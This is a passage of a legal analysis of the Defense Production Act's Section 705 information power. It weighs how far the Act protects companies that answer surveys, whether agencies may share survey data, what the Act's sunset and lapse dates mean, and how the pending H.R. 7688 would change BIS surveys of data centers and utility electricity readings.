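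Courts have not interpreted Section 707 in a case about data, but two older cases suggest how far it reaches. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military work first during the Vietnam War. The Fifth Circuit held that the DPA could excuse the delays even though officials had often made their requests informally, which suggests a generous reading. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), however, the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse companies that had produced Agent Orange and settled with veterans. Section 707 gives a company a defense in court, but the company still pays its own legal fees.

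The company also has to stay within the request. If BIS asks for monthly totals and a colocation provider sends 15-minute readings, the extra detail does not result from compliance. A provider that sends data in response to an informal phone call, or joins a voluntary pilot, probably has no protection under Section 707 either.

Because this protection covers a utility that answers even an invalid demand, the utility has little financial reason to challenge one. Its customers have more reason to sue, but courts treat their claim to the records as weaker than the utility's.

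### Sharing the readings and using them for enforcement

Under Section 705, confidential answers may not ordinarily be "published or disclosed", but the section does not make clear whether sharing them with another federal agency counts as disclosure.

The best argument that the ordinary confidentiality rule lets agencies share information with each other comes from the old paragraph on the wartime price-control office's information, which Congress removed in 1992. That paragraph barred disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress would not have needed to mention other agencies if the ordinary rule had already stopped agencies from sharing. In *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), BIS describes running surveys with partner agencies, which also suggests that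 the rule allows sharing.

On the other hand, "disclosed" has to cover more than "published", because giving a file to another department is a disclosure in ordinary English. A partner agency could also get what it needed from a final report without seeing each company's answers. On balance, BIS can probably share readings with a partner agency that needs them for the same defense study. It is much less clear that BIS could send the whole file to any agency interested in AI.

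The Under Secretary who heads BIS could settle the matter in a particular case by finding that the national defense required disclosure. Such a finding would be easy to justify if the readings suggested that a foreign military had computers in Ohio, but harder if environmental officials wanted the readings to check a data center's generator permits. A state attorney general might also want the readings to enforce a state law on frontier models, but giving them to a state is plainly a disclosure and would need the same finding.

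When agencies share information, the Paperwork Reduction Act applies the original penalties for unlawful disclosure to the officials who receive it, so the data would still be confidential at the second agency. But Section 705 would not stop that agency from acting on the data, because it restricts only publication and disclosure. It has no rule like the one that limits the EIA's confidential data to statistical purposes.

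The salt companies similarly argued that the Commission could require reports only for general economic surveys, not to enforce its orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *Morton Salt* that the Commission could use the information for any purpose within its duties. By the same reasoning, Commerce could use survey answers to enforce the DPA, for example by prosecuting a provider that had deliberately left out half its halls. A corporation could not refuse to answer on the ground that it might incriminate itself, since the privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. Until 1970, Section 705 gave individuals immunity when the government made them testify, but Congress removed that clause when it rewrote the general law on immunity.

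*Morton Salt* gives Commerce less support if it wants to enforce some law other than the DPA. BIS currently assures survey recipients that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, but the assurance does not mention investigations, so it does not resolve this issue.

If BIS collected readings for a genuine capacity study and an analyst noticed a suspicious site, the government could probably act on it, because agencies can generally use information they obtained lawfully. Using the readings as evidence at a public trial would disclose them, so the Under Secretary would first have to make a finding. The government would have a weaker case if it had planned from the start to use the readings to look for such sites.

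The most likely conflict is within BIS, because the bureau also enforces export controls on advanced chips. Its export investigators might want to know which data halls suddenly began drawing 20 megawatts. Part 702 does not expressly bar them from seeing survey answers, and a transfer between two offices of the same bureau may not count as a disclosure. But if they suspected a particular hall, they could use their separate subpoena power under the export-control law to demand its readings directly, without explaining how the inquiry related to defense production.

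## Whether the authority will remain in force

Section 705 will expire, along with most of the DPA, on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. The Act has had three other end dates since September 2025, and it lapsed for about six weeks after one of them.

### Four end dates

| End date | Law that set it | When it became law |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Annual defense authorization act | August 2018 |
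| January 30, 2026 | Stopgap funding law | November 12, 2025 |
| September 30, 2026 | Annual defense authorization act | December 2025 |
| December 11, 2026 | Stopgap funding law | September 2, 2026 |

The lapse began on October 1, 2025, the day the federal government shut down for lack of funding. It ended on November 12, when Congress's *Public Law 119-37* (2025) restored government funding and revived the DPA. The defense bill extended the DPA again a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

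The Defense Production Act's sunset date is almost certainly December 11, 2026, under the stopgap law in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The evidence for that date is the Senate's draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), which changes "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026" in Section 717, the Act's sunset provision. The House accepted the Senate's text on September 1, and the bill in that day's Congressional Record has the draft's later sections under the same numbers and with the same December date. Congress does not appear to have extended the Act further.

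Government funding also runs out on December 11. Congress has to pass a funding bill by then to avoid another shutdown, and that bill could extend the DPA. But if the two parties cannot agree on funding, the DPA could lapse again, even though hardly anyone in Congress wants it to. The annual defense bill could also extend the DPA, as it did in 2018 and 2025.

Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, including one from October 1990 to August 1991. The dates in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* suggest that Congress has been late more often than that. In 1995 and 2003, for example, it passed the extension about 11 weeks after the old end date, although temporary measures may have covered some of these gaps. The 2003 law also added industry studies to Section 705.

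Three times in 1991 and 1992, Congress backdated an extension to the day the Act had expired, which formally removed the gap. But the Constitution does not let the government punish someone for conduct that was legal at the time. If a data-center operator ignored a survey during a lapse, a backdated extension could not make that a crime, so BIS would have to set a new deadline.

The DPA will probably survive in some form, because Congress has renewed it so often. Short lapses and extensions are the more realistic problem for BIS, whose studies usually take 12 to 18 months. If BIS had begun a data-center study on the day the 2025 lapse ended, the Act would have reached at least two expiration dates before BIS finished.

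### The two-year clause

Section 717 ends Titles I, III and VII of the DPA on the sunset date, except for four listed sections. Section 705 is in Title VII and is not one of the four, so it ends on that date too. A note under Section 705 in the U.S. Code cites Section 717 as the provision that terminates it.

But the first sentence of Section 705 authorizes the President to obtain information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act ends on December 11, 2026, this seems to let the President keep obtaining information until December 2028. There are at least three ways to deal with the conflict.

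Under the immediate-end reading, Section 717 ends all of Section 705, including the two-year phrase. Congress could have exempted Section 705, as it did the sections on wage and price controls, liability protection, voluntary agreements between companies, and foreign-investment review. It changed that list in 2003 and rewrote the whole subsection in 2009, and both times it left Section 705 out. However, this reading would give the two-year phrase no effect, and courts try to avoid reading a statute that way.

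Under the full-extension reading, the specific words of Section 705 override the general sunset in Section 717, so the President keeps the entire power for two more years. BIS could then start a new industry study after the Act expired. This reading gives those words a clear purpose, but it treats Section 705 as a partial exception to Section 717, which does not mention one.

The full extension could also make Section 705 permanent. Four sections of the Act never expire, so someone could argue that the Act is always "in effect" and that the two years never begin. But then Congress would have had no reason to limit Section 705 to two extra years. The argument is somewhat stronger for foreign-investment reviews, because the Treasury Department's rules for them rely on Section 705 for subpoenas. Congress made those reviews permanent and presumably wanted the subpoenas to last as well. That reasoning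 would not help BIS get electricity readings from a data-center landlord.

The President keeps the power to request information for two years after the sunset, but only to finish business that began before it. Any request would still have to serve the Act's enforcement or administration, which by then would mainly mean enforcing old orders and overseeing old contracts. Under Section 706, the end of an authority does not "defeat any suit, action, or prosecution" over an earlier offense, even if the government starts the case after the authority ends. Section 717 lets the government carry out contracts, guarantees and other commitments it made before the sunset. Officials might need a company's records for either purpose.

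The winding-up reading is probably the best of the three, because it gives every provision an effect. Its weak point is the 2003 sentence on industry studies, which places them within the President's authority "under this section". A supporter of the full extension would argue from that wording that the whole authority lasts for the extra two years.

No court appears to have ruled on the conflict, and BIS does not appear to have published a view. The Congressional Research Service does not mention the two-year clause in its February account of the sunset, or where it discusses the sunset and the information power in a longer August report, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone about the 2025 lapse, concluded that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts but that existing ones continued. It did not discuss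 Section 705.

The 2025 lapse is probably weak evidence of what BIS would do, since the shutdown would have interrupted much of its survey work anyway. A cautious government lawyer would assume the power ends on the sunset date.

### Surveys sent shortly before or after a lapse

On November 16, 25 days before the Act was due to expire, the Defense Department and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, according to Newsroom America. If BIS had sent a data-center survey to colocation providers that day and Congress had then let the Act lapse, each company's obligations would have depended on its deadline and on how a court read the two-year clause.

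| Situation | Immediate end | Winding up | Full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline was December 1 and the company willfully missed it | The government can still prosecute, but BIS cannot issue a new subpoena | The government can prosecute, and BIS can subpoena records about the violation | The same, and BIS can still demand the answer |
| BIS sent the survey before the sunset, but the deadline is December 20 | Probably no duty to answer | Unclear, because the study had begun but may no longer serve any active program | The company must answer |
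| BIS sends a new survey on January 5 | No duty to answer | Probably no duty to answer | The company must answer |

The December 20 deadline is the hardest case. Section 706 preserves liabilities and offenses from before the sunset, but a company commits no offense until it misses its deadline. BIS could argue that the company became liable to answer when the survey arrived, so Section 706 preserves the duty. BIS could largely avoid the problem by setting deadlines before the sunset, but that would be difficult if Congress kept extending the Act by only ten weeks at a time.

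A lapse in the Act would be more likely to disrupt quarterly reports than a single survey, because some reports would almost certainly fall due during it. The reporting rule would probably survive. Part 702 was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July, after the 2025 lapse, so the reporting requirement would presumably resume when Congress revived the Act. During a lapse, a utility might still send its report to avoid preparing two later, especially since Section 707's protection from liability never expires.

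A lapse could also affect answers companies had already given. The rule against publishing them is part of Section 705, and the two-year phrase applies only to the power to collect information. If all of Section 705 ended at the sunset, a tenant's meter readings might lose that protection. They would not automatically become public, because a separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without authorization. A company could also argue that Section 706 preserves its existing right to confidentiality. Still, a colocation provider would have good reason to ask BIS for a written promise of confidentiality before sending three years of a tenant's readings.

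The Energy Department's grid funding is less exposed to a lapse. If the department had signed its agreement with Appalachian Power before the sunset, it could keep paying for the work and take steps to protect the money. It could use the agreement to require the company to supply load data, and that contractual duty would remain whatever happened to Section 705.

### A permanent statute with nearly the same wording

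The President also has power to collect information under 10 U.S.C. 4818, *Data collection authority of President*, which is part of the law governing the armed forces. That statute repeats most of Section 705's opening sentence and, like Section 705, requires officials to define an inquiry's scope and purpose first.

The opening sentence omits the words about the Act being in effect and the two years afterward. The Code lists no termination date for the provision, so it appears to be permanent.

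Congress may have wanted a second version so that the government would have an information power that did not depend on the next extension of the DPA. The provision became law on October 23, 1992, when the DPA had been expired since March 1. Congress renewed the DPA five days later and backdated the renewal.

The main difference is that information collected under 10 U.S.C. 4818 must serve the purposes of six chapters of defense law instead of those of the DPA. Those chapters mostly concern the Defense Department's policies on the industrial base, including periodic assessments of what American industry can supply. They define that base to include organizations engaged in production, services or "information technology activities".

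A data-center operator fits that definition fairly well. If the Defense Department were assessing whether it could get enough computing in a war, the President could reasonably ask a colocation provider how much power each hall can supply and how much its tenants use. A utility is a harder case because, although it provides a service, these chapters lack the DPA's definition of national defense, which expressly covers energy production. The government would have to argue that it cannot assess the supply of computing without knowing the supply of electricity, which is sensible but is an extra step that the DPA does not require.

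A search for AI training runs would face the same objection as under Section 705, because it would not assess what industry can supply.

The provision also has practical disadvantages. It gives the power to the President, not to BIS or the Defense Secretary. The 2012 order that BIS relies on delegates powers under the DPA, so the President would probably have to sign a new delegation. BIS wrote Part 702 for DPA surveys, so the government would have to write or adapt regulations for this power. Section 707 would not protect a company that answered, because it covers only compliance with the DPA. There appears to be no well-documented case of a president using 10 U.S.C. 4818 to survey an industry. The provision might be a useful fallback if the DPA lapsed for a year, but it would take too long to set up for a six-week lapse.

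### The House bill to extend the Act to 2031

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would replace the short extensions with a five-year one. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it on February 25 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on April 15.

Despite the unanimous vote, the bill is not yet law. U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 7688* (2026) is on the calendar for a vote by the full House, but the House does not appear to have passed it. The bill had no Senate companion as of August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have added matching text to the annual defense bill. Like the unfinished energy bills, H. R. 7688 will expire on January 3 unless Congress passes it in some form.

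The bill would move the sunset to September 30, 2031, which would probably matter more for a data-center survey than any of the bill's other changes. BIS could plan a three-year study, or set up quarterly reports with an end date, without wondering whether its authority would last until the next deadline. The Congressional Research Service lists no change to the two-year clause, so the conflict with Section 717 would probably return in 2031.

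The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for anyone who refuses to provide information and for officials who break the confidentiality rule. The change may be smaller than it looks, because general federal sentencing law already allows courts to fine an organization up to $200,000 for most offenses that carry a year in prison.

A separate provision would bar the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information. The bill defines this as information whose loss or unauthorized disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. A 100-megawatt customer's monthly electricity use is not personal information, so the bar would hardly affect a survey of large sites. It could affect a search for small clusters hidden in homes, which would require household readings like those in *Naperville*.

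The proposed Subcommittee on Emerging Technology could do more to change the legal argument. It would be part of the Defense Production Act Committee, the group of agencies that coordinates use of the Act. Under the bill, the subcommittee would study how certain technologies affect activities essential to the national defense, and it would have to consider AI when choosing which technologies to study. Critics of the 2023 order argued that AI had little to do with administering the Act. If Congress passed this provision, studying AI's effects on national defense would itself be part of administering the Act.

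That would help BIS justify a survey of how much computing and electricity the defense industry needs. It would help much less with finding undeclared training runs, because the subcommittee would analyze technologies but have no power to regulate their developers. A utility could still object that its customers' meter readings had little to do with the subcommittee's work.

The bill would also let the President use the Title I powers to give defense orders priority only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes no such condition on the power to collect information, so BIS could apparently keep running peacetime surveys. But if the Energy Department wanted load data to support a Title I order for transformers, it would first need a qualifying emergency. President Trump's 2025 declaration of an energy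 emergency would probably be enough while it remained in force.

The bill would also repeal Section 723, which deals with offset agreements in foreign arms sales. Companies' annual reports on those agreements are the closest precedent for regular reporting under the DPA. Without them, BIS would find it harder to show that Congress had ever accepted a permanent reporting duty under the Act.
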